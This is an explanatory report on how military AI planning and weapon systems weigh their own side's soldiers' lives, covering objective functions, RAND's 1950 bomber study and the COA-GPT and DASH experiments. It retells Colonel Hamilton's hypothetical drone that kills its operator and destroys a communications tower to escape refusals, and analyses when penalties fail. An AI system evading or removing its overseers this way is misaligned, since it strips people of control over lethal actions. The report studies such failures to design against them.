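# Can military AI be designed to protect a side's own troops?

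## What it means for a machine to treat soldiers as expendable

Armed forces use software to draft plans, match weapons to targets, steer vehicles and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Each program works towards a goal that somebody wrote, such as taking a bridge, destroying a missile battery or getting ammunition forward by noon. Whoever writes the goal can leave out the lives of soldiers on their own side, or give them too little weight. This report is about whether designers can prevent that, and what it would take.

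Suppose a brigade has to seize a river crossing, and its planning software gives the staff two plans. The fast plan takes six hours, and the software estimates that nine of the brigade's soldiers would die. The slow plan takes eighteen hours, with an estimated three deaths. If the software ranks plans by speed alone, it ranks the fast plan first, and would do so even if the estimate were ninety deaths.

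The ranking comes from an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes and that a planning or learning system tries to maximize. If the formula includes deaths, the ranking depends on the exchange rate, which is the amount of mission success the formula treats as equal to one death on the system's own side. The fast plan saves twelve hours but leads to six more deaths, so it ranks higher if the exchange rate is less than two hours of delay per death. A formula that leaves deaths out has an exchange rate of zero.

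Human decisions have the same parts, though people rarely spell them out. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), DeWees, Umphres and Tung, three Air Force officers, describe a fighter pilot who can attack a missile battery from long range, which is safer, or from close in, which is riskier but more likely to work. She has to list her options and the possible results (battery destroyed or not, pilot alive or not), estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much destroying the battery matters compared with her own life and the lives of others. The officers would give most of the listing and estimating to machines and leave the valuing to people. In their example of valuing, a commander might assign 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. If those points match her values, she should have no preference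 between destroying one carrier with no losses and destroying two carriers while losing two jets. If she does have a preference, the points are wrong, and software that uses them will make choices she would have rejected.

### Why the standard cannot be zero deaths

A good commander might pick the fast plan at the river if enemy reserves were due in ten hours and another brigade would lose far more soldiers crossing after that. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), its manual for weighing such choices, allows this. Soldiers are to accept no unnecessary risk, meaning risk that contributes nothing meaningful to the mission or needlessly endangers lives. But commanders "need not be risk averse", and they may order even high-risk operations if they judge that the benefits exceed the costs.

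In *Take No Casualties*, US Army colonel Eikenberry (1996) wrote that soldiers and armies are ultimately a means to an end. Germany took over 150,000 casualties in its attack on France in 1940, and he doubted that its General Staff would have succeeded if it had discarded every painful option at the start. He also described how the US Army of his day wrote casualties into its training standards. An infantry battalion could lose up to 30 percent of its strength while defending and still pass. But it failed if it suffered a single casualty from friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, even if it annihilated a huge attacking force.

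Both of those standards are constraints, limits that a plan must respect however high it scores otherwise. The 30 percent limit alone gives no reason to prefer a defence that loses 5 percent of the battalion to one that loses 29 percent, because both pass.

A machine treats soldiers as expendable when its calculation gives their loss no weight, or less weight than the accountable authority would give it. The accountable authority is the person who is entitled to accept the risk and answers for it. In the US Army, a commander sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk he or she is willing to accept, and a subordinate who cannot reduce the danger to that level must send the decision up the chain of command. Because zero deaths has been ruled out as a standard, this definition does not depend on the number of deaths. A plan in which fifty soldiers die may be acceptable if the commander weighed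 their lives and judged the objective worth the loss. Software would treat even a single soldier as expendable if it chose a plan that saved four minutes but killed that soldier, and nobody with authority would have made the trade.

Under this definition, software that faithfully copies a callous commander passes the test. That seems right for judging a machine, because the fault lies with the commander, but it means that soldiers can still die for very little even when the machine passes. DeWees and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own scheme, which serves whatever values the decision-maker states and doesn't guarantee that those values are good.

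In practice, the authority may never have stated a weight for soldiers' lives. Eikenberry observed that a statesman who declared a conflict worth 50 casualties would invite the enemy to inflict 51. He also wanted the military to keep casualty limits out of its doctrine and to consider losses "seriously, but implicitly", because he feared that an explicit goal would make commanders timid. He offered this as speculation, and it may have been sound advice for officers, who bring their own unstated values to a decision. Software has no such values, so if nobody enters a weight for soldiers' lives, the weight is zero or whatever default a developer left in the code. His worry about timidity still applies, because software that gives each death a high enough weight will never recommend an attack.

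### Risk to the mission and risk to the force

Military staffs distinguish risk to the mission, the chance that an operation fails to achieve its purpose, from risk to the force, the chance of harm to the people and equipment that carry it out. Gervais and Brookshire write in *Operationalizing Risk Management for Division and Corps* that generals must accept risk to get any use out of their combat power, while their staffs collect the information that lets them keep both kinds of risk low. Measures that reduce harm to one's own troops, known as force protection, can take time, which adds to the risk to the mission. Some also shift the danger onto other people. For example, heavy shelling before an infantry assault on a town protects the infantry but endangers anyone still living there.

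The Army's written procedure blends risk to soldiers with risk to the mission. Staffs rate each hazard's probability on five steps from "frequent" to "unlikely" and its severity on four steps from "catastrophic" to "negligible", then use a matrix to find the risk level. "Catastrophic" covers complete mission failure as well as death, whether of one soldier or forty. The manual describes the top risk level as an expected loss of the ability to accomplish the mission. An experienced officer can fill in what the labels omit, but a program that took its severity scores straight from this scheme could not distinguish a plan that will probably fail from one that will probably succeed and kill a platoon.

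NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) builds risk management into every stage of planning and pairs the comparison of courses of action with a risk assessment. Planners should therefore consider losses at that point at least, though it is less certain that they do. Zimmerman, a US Army major, writes that leaders seldom specifically address either risk to force or risk to mission, and that the Army's risk process is not working effectively. This is one officer's judgement, but if it is even roughly right, the weights that software needs are often not written down.

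The distinction between the two risks matters to designers of planning software, because adding them into one number requires an exchange rate, and a commander who gets only the total cannot see what rate the software used. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making* lists both terms among the "legacy terms or fallacies" of US joint doctrine and calls them useless for long-term competition between states. It may be right about competition at that level.

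### The kinds of system involved

Planning software generates or ranks courses of action but does not fire weapons. Newer versions use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for having such agents process incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders at every level. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it is unclear where this use of AI falls under Pentagon policy, which classifies weapons. Yet planning software can put far more soldiers at risk than any single weapon can.

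Targeting aids help to find a target or choose the weapon to use against it. The US Army, for instance, has used machine learning to choose the right "shooter" for a target found by an overhead sensor. An autonomous weapon goes further, since once activated it can select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition, so other governments may define the term differently. Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition in the early 1990s, before the current wave of AI. The remaining kind is the uncrewed ground vehicle, a remotely driven or partly autonomous land robot that carries supplies, wounded soldiers, sensors or weapons. Its main promise is that it can go where a soldier would otherwise have to go.

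People usually describe control over a weapon by a human's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can approve or stop the attack. These labels describe how a military uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" is also not a legal term in the United States. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, before the latest revision in 2023, that the phrase had never appeared in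 Pentagon policy. A White House memorandum has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update that policy again within 90 days.

### Three routes to harm

Military AI systems can harm their own side's soldiers by sacrificing them to achieve an objective, by mistaking them for the enemy, or by treating a person as an obstacle. These problems need different remedies. Weighing soldiers' lives properly will fix a plan that sacrifices them too readily, but it won't help a sensor distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones.

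In the river crossing, the machine treats soldiers as expendable. Every component works as designed and the estimates may be accurate, but soldiers die because the objective function gives their lives too little weight or none. This can happen without artificial intelligence. In RAND's 1950 bomber study, human analysts left the lives of aircrew out of the score. Today it is most likely to happen in planning software. It is also hard to detect afterwards, because a plan that wastes lives can look the same from the outside as one that sacrifices them deliberately.

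Official policy is most clearly concerned with mistaken identity. One purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 edition's list of causes, reproduced in a notice by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy hacking. US Patriot missile batteries misidentified and shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Delay can have the same effect as a bad sensor. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The article's question is whether the original approval still covers each tank, but friendly vehicles could also have driven into the area in those 20 minutes.

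The weights a system gives to friendly and hostile losses affect its risk of firing on its own side by mistake, because they determine how certain it must be before it fires. Let *p* be the probability that a radar contact is hostile, *G* the gain from destroying a hostile one, and *L* the loss from destroying a friendly one. Firing has a positive expected score when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a friendly aircraft counts nine times as much as a hostile one, the weapon should hold fire until the probability passes 90 percent. If the two count equally, the threshold is 50 percent. If *L* is zero, the rule favors firing at any contact with even a slight chance of being hostile. Any firing threshold implies some ratio between *L* and *G*, even if nobody chose that ratio explicitly. Even a correct ratio cannot protect a friendly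 crew if the sensor wrongly identifies their aircraft as hostile with 99 percent confidence.

In the obstacle case, a person stands in the way of a system's task. A simple example is a supply vehicle that is penalized for every minute of delay but not for hitting a soldier on the road. A subtler example is a weapon system that earns points for destroying targets but must wait for an operator's approval before each attack. An operator who refuses a strike lowers the score just as a jammed radio would. If the system can get around the refusal, doing so scores higher, unless the designers have made respecting the refusal count toward the score or blocked the workaround with a constraint.

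This argument requires only that the machine's formula leave something out, not that the machine be malicious. How worrying it is depends on what the system can do. A drone that can only follow a route, dive or abort has no way to get around its operator, but an agent that can "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps, as Scale AI describes its concept, might find one.

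## How an objective function puts a price on a soldier's life

In March 1950 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, finished a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson, who had analyzed bomber operations during the Second World War, led the work. According to *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017), Paxson asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material for atomic bombs and a fixed budget to buy and run a bomber force for four years. The team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

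Paxson proposed sending large numbers of cheap propeller aircraft. Many would carry no atomic bomb and serve as decoys, giving the Soviet defences more targets than they could handle. Losses would be high, but enough bombers would get through. Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that the objective function gave zero weight to the crews' lives because they seemed impossible to quantify.

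The team also counted crews in an alternative version of the model. Watts writes that Paxson tried to maximize damage per pound of aircraft lost and damage per aircrew lost, as well as damage per dollar. Ranking by dollars or by pounds favored a bomber of about 107,000 pounds, while ranking by crews favored one of about 170,000. So "zero weight" is accurate for the main calculation, but the team did consider crews separately and had no way to put them and dollars into the same sum.

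Analysts had handled losses differently during the war. In his 1955 lecture paper *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, described the problem of choosing a formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. The criterion was to minimize losses while achieving a given amount of destruction. He pointed out that maximizing destruction for a given number of aircraft lost would produce the same answer, provided the attack was the same size. Losses were either the quantity to minimize or the limit. Paxson's limits were instead money and fissile material. In his main calculation, losing a crew on the way to the target lowered the score because its bomb did no damage, but losing a crew on the way home did not change the score.

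Hitch also explained why the wartime approach was hard to apply to long-range planning. The wartime analyst already knew the aircraft, their number, the targets and the bombs, but an analyst planning a force ten years ahead knows none of these. Ten unknowns with four possible values each give over a million cases, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Hitch thought that most failed analyses fail here, because they include useless detail or exclude something critical.

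### What angered the Air Force

Many of the generals who received the study were former pilots, and Banzhaf says that its failure to weigh the crews' lives offended them. They also wanted jets. General George Kenney complained to the Air Force chief of staff about RAND's "budget" bombers. His staff at the Air University wrote a detailed critique, arguing that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money, and that Paxson had been wrong to assume a single strike, since surviving bombers could fly again.

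It is hard to say how much of the anger was about lives, because Watts's account of the rejection focuses on jets, budgets and the single-strike scenario. Valuing the crews might not have produced the aircraft the generals wanted, since the version of the model that did so still favored a turboprop, though a heavier one.

In a June 1950 memorandum, the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer identified another fault in Paxson's analysis. Paxson had treated the supply of fissile material as fixed, although the Air Force could have bought more with enough time and money. With a large budget but a fixed number of bombs, the calculation allocated money to decoys, many of which served little purpose except to be shot down. A badly chosen constraint can therefore waste lives too, and giving lives more weight may only partly correct this.

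RAND rushed out a second study that considered only the type of bomber, used the Air Force's own attack plan and allowed for more than one strike. In his proposal for RAND's next big project, on air defence, Edward Barlow warned that analysts tended to stop seriously considering whatever they could not yet quantify.

### Three plans for one hill

A small example shows what the missing weight does. Suppose a battalion has three ways to take a hill. Plan A has a 90 percent chance of success and 12 expected deaths. Plan B has an 80 percent chance and 4 expected deaths, and plan C a 60 percent chance and 1. Success is worth 100 points, failure is worth nothing, and each death costs *k* points. The score of a plan is then

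100 × (chance of success) − *k* × (expected deaths).

The number *k* is the exchange rate. The table gives the scores at several values of it.

| Points per death (*k*) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 | A |
| 1 | 78 | 76 | 59 | A |
| 2 | 66 | 72 | 58 | B |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 55 | B |
| 10 | −30 | 40 | 50 | C |

A earns ten more points for success than B but has eight more deaths, so it ranks above B only while *k*, the number of points subtracted per death, is below 10/8, or 1.25. B earns twenty more points than C but has three more deaths, so it ranks above C only while *k* is below 20/3, or about 6.7. When *k* is zero, deaths don't affect the score, so A comes first.

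Few officers could say whether a death is worth 1.25 points or 6.7, but they could more easily estimate how many deaths would cancel out the whole value of taking the hill. At 1.25 points per death it would take 80, and at 6.7 it would take 15. An officer who is sure that the true figure lies between those two can rank B first, because B comes first at every rate in that range. So the rate often doesn't need to be precise, but it needs care when the plans have similar scores or the true value is near a switching point.

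The rate can also be too high. Staying put scores zero because it brings no success and no deaths. Once the rate exceeds 60 points per death, even plan C scores below zero, so the software recommends staying put. Eikenberry feared that explicit casualty goals would lead to this kind of timidity.

### Should anyone state the rate?

RAND's staff came to call the choice of what to count, and how, the "criterion problem". Hirshleifer attributed it to missing prices. A business can add up its revenue and costs because both are in dollars, but bomber crews have no market price. The cost of training a replacement sets a minimum value for a lost man. Hirshleifer wrote that if a man costs $10,000 to replace, the Air Force may still prefer losing $15,000 of equipment to losing him. There must be some limit to the equipment it would give up, and he wanted analysts to value a lost man at that limit,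 "cold-blooded as it may sound".

He developed the argument in January 1951 with Armen Alchian, Hitch and three other RAND colleagues. They accepted that lives have a value beyond the money invested in training, and that any prediction of the right exchange rate between lives and dollars would be very uncertain. They proposed that analysts start without one and work out the efficient frontier, the set of plans for which no alternative offers both fewer deaths and at least as much mission success. (RAND's version traded lives against dollars, but the logic is the same.) The Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff would then pick a point on the frontier. But "any such selection implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars", they wrote, and if designers could learn that ratio early, they could build it into their search for the best system. They thought this was probably impossible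 for the bombers, but they still wanted analysts to avoid, whenever possible, presenting only a frontier.

Nine years later Hitch took a different view. Banzhaf reports that Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, thought analysts should not try to set a single price for lives. They considered the obvious sources for a price, such as past decisions, court awards, lost income and the cost of saving lives elsewhere. Each might help with a particular problem, but none gave a generally valid figure. They recommended showing decision-makers the frontier and the trade-offs along it.

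In the hill example, plans A, B and C are all on the frontier. A plan with a 75 percent chance of success and six expected deaths is not, because B is more likely to succeed and has fewer expected deaths. The frontier is useful because the staff can use software to discard every wasteful plan before anyone argues about what a life is worth.

A choice reveals something about the rate, but less than Alchian and his colleagues claimed. A commander who picks B reveals only that he values avoiding a death at between 1.25 and 6.7 points. Some sensible choices fit no single rate. A plan D with a 65 percent chance of success and three expected deaths would be on the frontier, since C has fewer deaths but a lower chance of success, and B has a higher chance but more deaths. D outscores B only if each death deducts more than 15 points, and it outscores C only if each death deducts less than 2.5. No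 rate satisfies both conditions, so software that maximizes this score will never recommend D. Yet a commander who had decided to accept no more than three expected deaths would pick D over C, because it offers a better chance of taking the hill. To find D, he would have to see the frontier or give the software his limit as a constraint.

This favors Hitch and McKean when a commander has time to compare a few plans, but it is less useful for the machines that most need guidance. Systems that learn by trial and error usually maximize a single score over millions of attempts, and nobody can choose from a frontier after each one. An autonomous weapon has to act within seconds. Somebody must set a rate or a constraint for these systems in advance.

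A ratio such as damage per aircrew lost needs no exchange rate between damage and lives, but Watts notes Hitch and McKean's warning that a ratio can hide the absolute size of the gain or the cost. In the hill example, plan C gives 60 percentage points of success per expected death, B gives 20 and A gives 7.5, so C ranks first whatever the hill is worth. A token patrol with a 5 percent chance of success and 0.05 expected deaths would rank above all three, at 100 points per death.

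### Where a rate could come from

In a 1963 Harvard dissertation, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried to work out from the Air Force's own decisions how much it valued a pilot's life. The Air Force expected to spend $80 million designing an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber. Carlson allowed for cost overruns and upkeep, assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million. He also studied the manual that told pilots when to eject from an aircraft with faulty controls and when to try to land it, and derived a minimum of $270,000 from it.

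The two figures are consistent because both are lower bounds. But a program would make very different choices depending on which one it used, and neither came from a decision made in combat. Carlson suspected that the capsule figure was high partly because the generals who approved it had been pilots themselves, and partly because the spending improved morale by showing crews that the Air Force valued them. At times he seems to have wondered whether the Air Force was overvaluing its pilots.

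Carlson also looked at the extra pay pilots accepted for taking on risk. They received about $2,280 more a year for an added yearly risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000. Carlson did not divide the pay by the risk, but Banzhaf does and gets $491,000 to $983,000 per life, less than the generals had implied with the capsule. People who volunteer to fly warplanes probably mind the risk less than most, so the figure may not hold for other troops.

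In 1968 Thomas Schelling, who had supervised Carlson, asked what it was worth to reduce the risk of death. He added "Worth to whom?" and answered that it was to the people who might die. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, the journal version of his history, says that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of valuing life by talking about risk, but made them worse. Military practice mostly doesn't base the value on the preferences of those at risk. Banzhaf remarks that a commander such as General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, would certainly consider casualties but would hardly weigh them by his men's preferences. The points scheme that DeWees and his fellow officers published in *War on the Rocks* likewise takes its values from the commander, without asking the pilots.

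### How lives can still count for too little

Even with a weight above zero, soldiers' lives may not get the weight the commander intended. One common reason is that the objective function counts units instead of people. Hitch's wartime analysts could safely count aircraft because bombers of the same type carried crews of about the same size. Counting units fails when they carry different numbers of people. Software that deducts ten points for each vehicle lost scores the loss of two empty supply robots as worse than the loss of one troop carrier with ten people aboard. US Army researchers scored their experimental planning program COA-GPT in a similar way, with a fixed deduction for each friendly unit destroyed. In DeWees and colleagues' example, the deduction for a lost jet is 500 points whether the pilot ejects safely or dies.

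RAND's results suggest that the unit used to count losses matters a lot. Ranking by pounds of aircraft lost or by dollars led to the same 107,000-pound bomber, but counting crews raised the recommended weight by nearly 60 percent.

An objective function can also undervalue soldiers' lives by ending the score too early. Paxson's calculation ended after one strike, so it gave no value to what a surviving crew could do later. Hitch raised the general problem that one solution may be better for 1956 but worse for 1960, and he admitted that putting dates into a model was neither easy nor painless.

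Software that also scores later battles can protect soldiers even if its formula places no value on their lives. Suppose that each death on the hill lowers the battalion's chance of winning each of its next three battles by half a percentage point, and that each of those battles is also worth 100 points. Software that scored all four battles would lose 1.5 points per death, which is enough to move it from plan A to plan B. But this protects soldiers only because they are useful in later battles, so the protection shrinks as the campaign nears its end and disappears in the final battle, where the software returns to plan A. It also doesn't cover a soldier whose wounds have already ended his part in the fighting. A designer who wants lives to count for their own sake has to give them a separate weight.

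The score also counts deaths only as an average. Plan B's four expected deaths could mean that about four soldiers die each time, or that nobody dies in 99 cases out of 100 and 400 die in the other, perhaps because the route crosses a dam that the enemy might blow up. Both possibilities score 76 if *k* is 1, and their scores are equal for any other value of *k* too. Yet a commander may have strong reasons to treat them differently, since losing 400 soldiers at once could destroy the battalion and leave a gap in the line.

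Hitch wrote that maximizing the expected outcome can lead to a reckless strategy and possible catastrophe. An analyst could replace the raw numbers with a scale that gives very large losses disproportionate weight, but Hitch thought it rarely possible to set such a scale objectively. He thought the opposite rule, choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, was too cautious against any enemy who makes mistakes. He found no satisfactory general answer, but suggested looking for a plan that does well in most circumstances, or calculating the cost of insuring against the catastrophe and letting the Air Force decide whether to pay it. A modern designer could also set a separate limit on the chance of a very large loss.

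Finally, the estimate of deaths may be wrong. The score multiplies *k* by the expected deaths, so halving the estimate has the same effect as halving the value of a life. Errors in combat models can be much larger. Paxson's team calculated that an enemy fighter in a good position would shoot down a bomber 60 percent of the time, but in the Second World War the figure had been about 2 percent. An overestimate like this would make software too cautious, and an underestimate would make it put troops at too much risk, even if the weight in the code was what the commander had asked for.

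Relying on a single best guess makes such errors likely. Hitch imagined a plan that depended on ten uncertain facts, with the analyst having a 60 percent chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent. A casualty estimate from one simulated battle, run on the staff's best guesses about the enemy, is suspect for the same reason. Running many battles with different assumptions helps, as long as the software shows the commander how widely the results vary.

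### Hamilton's drone

The best-known story about a military objective function was told by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In it, a simulated drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say over each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so an operator who refused an attack was an obstacle to scoring, and the drone killed the operator. After the trainers added a penalty for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to call off attacks.

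News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run. He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, in simulation or elsewhere, and it doesn't show how likely the behavior is. It is only an argument, and whether the argument works depends on details that Hamilton's short version didn't specify. The most important is what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the drone needs approval before each attack, it can't get approval after killing the operator, so it earns no more points. Killing the operator raises the drone's score only if silence counts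 as permission. The simulation must also allow the drone to attack the operator and the tower, and the training must be long enough for it to discover that attacking them raises its score.

Under those assumptions, the drone could score more by killing its operator. Say it finds 40 sites worth ten points each, and the operator would refuse 15 of them. Obeying earns 250 points, while killing the operator at the start earns 400 before any penalty. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator would not deter the drone, but a 200-point penalty would. On a longer mission in which the operator refused 30 sites, the drone would gain 300 points by killing the operator, so the 200-point penalty would fail. Enough targets will outweigh any fixed penalty. A rule that bars the drone from attacking the operator at any score avoids this problem.

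As the tower example shows, penalties and rules protect only what the designer thought to list. If the trainers had also penalized destroying the tower, the drone could have flown behind a ridge where the operator's signal did not reach. Counting silence as a refusal would remove the reward for every way of cutting off contact with the operator, and the designer would not have to foresee any of them.

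## What simulated battles show

Hamilton's drone story did not come from a simulation, but other researchers have run simulated battles in which software planned the attack. Some recorded how many units the software's side lost. In one US Army experiment, the software scored well but lost more of its own units than rival methods did.

### The COA-GPT experiment

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory tested whether a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to write its own, could draft courses of action. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one that took only text and one that also took an image of the battlefield. OpenAI has replaced those models several times since, so the results don't measure what current systems can do.

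The battle took place in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that Army researchers had modified to resemble a real operation. An American task force had to cross a river from west to east, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. It had 16 units: nine armor, three mechanized infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. The enemy had 17 units, controlled by the game's built-in program.

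The model received the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. Within seconds it wrote a plan with one order for each friendly unit. In some versions of the test, a human then sent corrections and the model revised the plan. Once the battle began, each unit followed its order to the end. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times, for a total of 50 battles per version.

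The score rose by ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It fell by ten points for each unit that retreated over a bridge it had already crossed and for each friendly unit lost. This rule improved on Paxson's main bomber calculation, which deducted nothing for lost crews. But it made losses easy to offset, since one bridge crossing or one destroyed enemy unit made up for the loss of a friendly unit.

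| What one unit does | Points |
|---|---|
| Holds back and survives | 0 |
| Crosses a bridge and survives | +10 |
| Crosses a bridge, destroys nothing and does not survive | 0 |
| Crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and does not survive | +10 |
| Crosses a bridge, destroys two enemy units and does not survive | +20 |

Under this rule, sending a unit across a bridge to certain destruction scores the same as keeping it safe. If the unit destroys even one enemy unit first, sending it scores higher. Whole plans can also score the same despite different losses. Suppose all 16 units cross. A plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses ten of its own scores 160 + 170 − 100, or 230. A plan that destroys ten enemy units and loses three scores 160 + 100 − 30, also 230, though it loses seven fewer units. The rule also lists no points for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the attack.

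Goecks and Waytowich compared their system with earlier programs that used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a score. They also had a human expert fight the battle 15 times. Before any human had corrected its plans, the text-only version beat the average score of every earlier program. The version with the image roughly matched the earlier programs at first and overtook them after human corrections. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below the human expert's.

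COA-GPT also had higher friendly casualties than the methods it was compared with, even with human feedback. It destroyed about as many enemy units as they did. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. The paper's abstract and conclusions do not mention COA-GPT's higher losses.

The score counted only bridge crossings, retreats, enemy losses and friendly losses. If the text-only version destroyed about as many enemy units as the earlier programs, lost more of its own and still scored higher, it must have moved more units over the bridges or pulled fewer back. The points for advancing outweighed the deductions for the extra losses.

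The human lost fewer units and destroyed more of the enemy, which makes it hard to defend COA-GPT's losses as necessary for success. Its plans were well short of the best achievable combination of low losses and damage to the enemy. However, the human had the advantage of being able to react as the battle went on.

### Where the extra losses came from

Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this advantage explains the casualties. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the human and the reinforcement-learning agents controlled their units throughout. COA-GPT's instructions allowed it to send a unit either to a point on the map, fighting whatever it met on the way, or after a particular enemy unit. Because it gave no further orders, a unit that ran into heavy fire kept going. The human had only the same two kinds of command, but could use the first at any time to pull a unit back behind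 its own line.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it, because the methods also differed in other ways. The strongest of the earlier programs had practiced in 112,000 simulated battles, whereas the language model had never fought on this map. An agent could have learned from practice which bridge was deadly, even if it could give only one order per unit.

The scoring rule can't have taught the language model to sacrifice units for points, because the model did not train on the rule and its instructions did not include it. The reinforcement-learning agents did learn by raising a score. If it was the same score, as the comparison implies, agents that pursued it directly lost fewer units than a model that had never seen it. A weak penalty for losses doesn't force an agent to lose units, especially when surviving units can earn more points.

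The scoring rule can still do harm, because the researchers used it to decide which method was best. A team that keeps whichever version scores highest will drift towards plans that cross more bridges and lose more units, even if no model is given the score. This experiment had a separate casualty count, but a reader who looked only at the total score would have missed the losses.

The instructions gave the model little reason to protect anyone. The mission statement told it to move its forces across the river, "destroy all hostile forces" and seize the objective. The general instructions required it to explain why each plan was feasible, suitable, different from the others and acceptable. An acceptable plan had to "balance cost and risk with advantage gained". That phrase was the only hint that losses mattered. The instructions did not specify that cost included soldiers or set a limit on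 it, and the model could meet the requirement just by claiming that its plan was acceptable.

The human feedback didn't ask for fewer friendly losses either. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers sent the same two messages for every plan, both about destroying the enemy. The first told the model to make both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second told it to send only the reconnaissance unit to one of the bridges and to split the rest of the force, apart from the aviation, into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. Scores rose on average and varied less after feedback, but the experiment didn't test whether a commander who asked for fewer losses would have got a safer plan.

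A fairly simple follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could first let the model issue new orders every minute without changing its instructions, then return to a single set of orders and add an instruction that losses must stay low. If the first change cut casualties and the second did not, the problem would be that the model could not adjust its orders during the battle. If the added instruction cut casualties, the problem would be that the original instructions did not tell the model to protect its troops.

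### What the armed forces have measured since

The Army has continued to develop COA-GPT, and in July 2026 used it in Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can now show the system what they intend by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings and the mental load on staff. The laboratory's account, published on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended, gives no results and does not mention casualties as something to measure.

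In 2025, the US Air Force ran the second in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the tools' plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

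The tools gave more solutions than anyone could read. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force account, that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At around 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the options for a single problem. In practice software will have to rank or filter them, and the outcome will depend on what the ranking or filter counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, said he hoped the next one would help to show risk and "material gain/loss". Counting material losses is a start, but it has the same weakness as Paxson's pounds of aircraft.

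The third experiment, in September 2025, gave harder problems to American, British and Canadian personnel and to tools from several companies. The tasks included planning airstrikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

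The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best tool against human performance in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organizers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience in electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data in the briefing documents so that its software could read them. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

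Even if the 97 percent figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the plans protected the troops who would carry them out. Both plans for the river crossing at the start of this report would count as viable, though one kills six more soldiers. Ohlund said that the tools took account of risk, along with fuel, time and routes, but the published results give no figure for friendly losses. A tool could pass every test the Air Force has reported and still always choose whichever of two workable plans kills more of its own side's troops.

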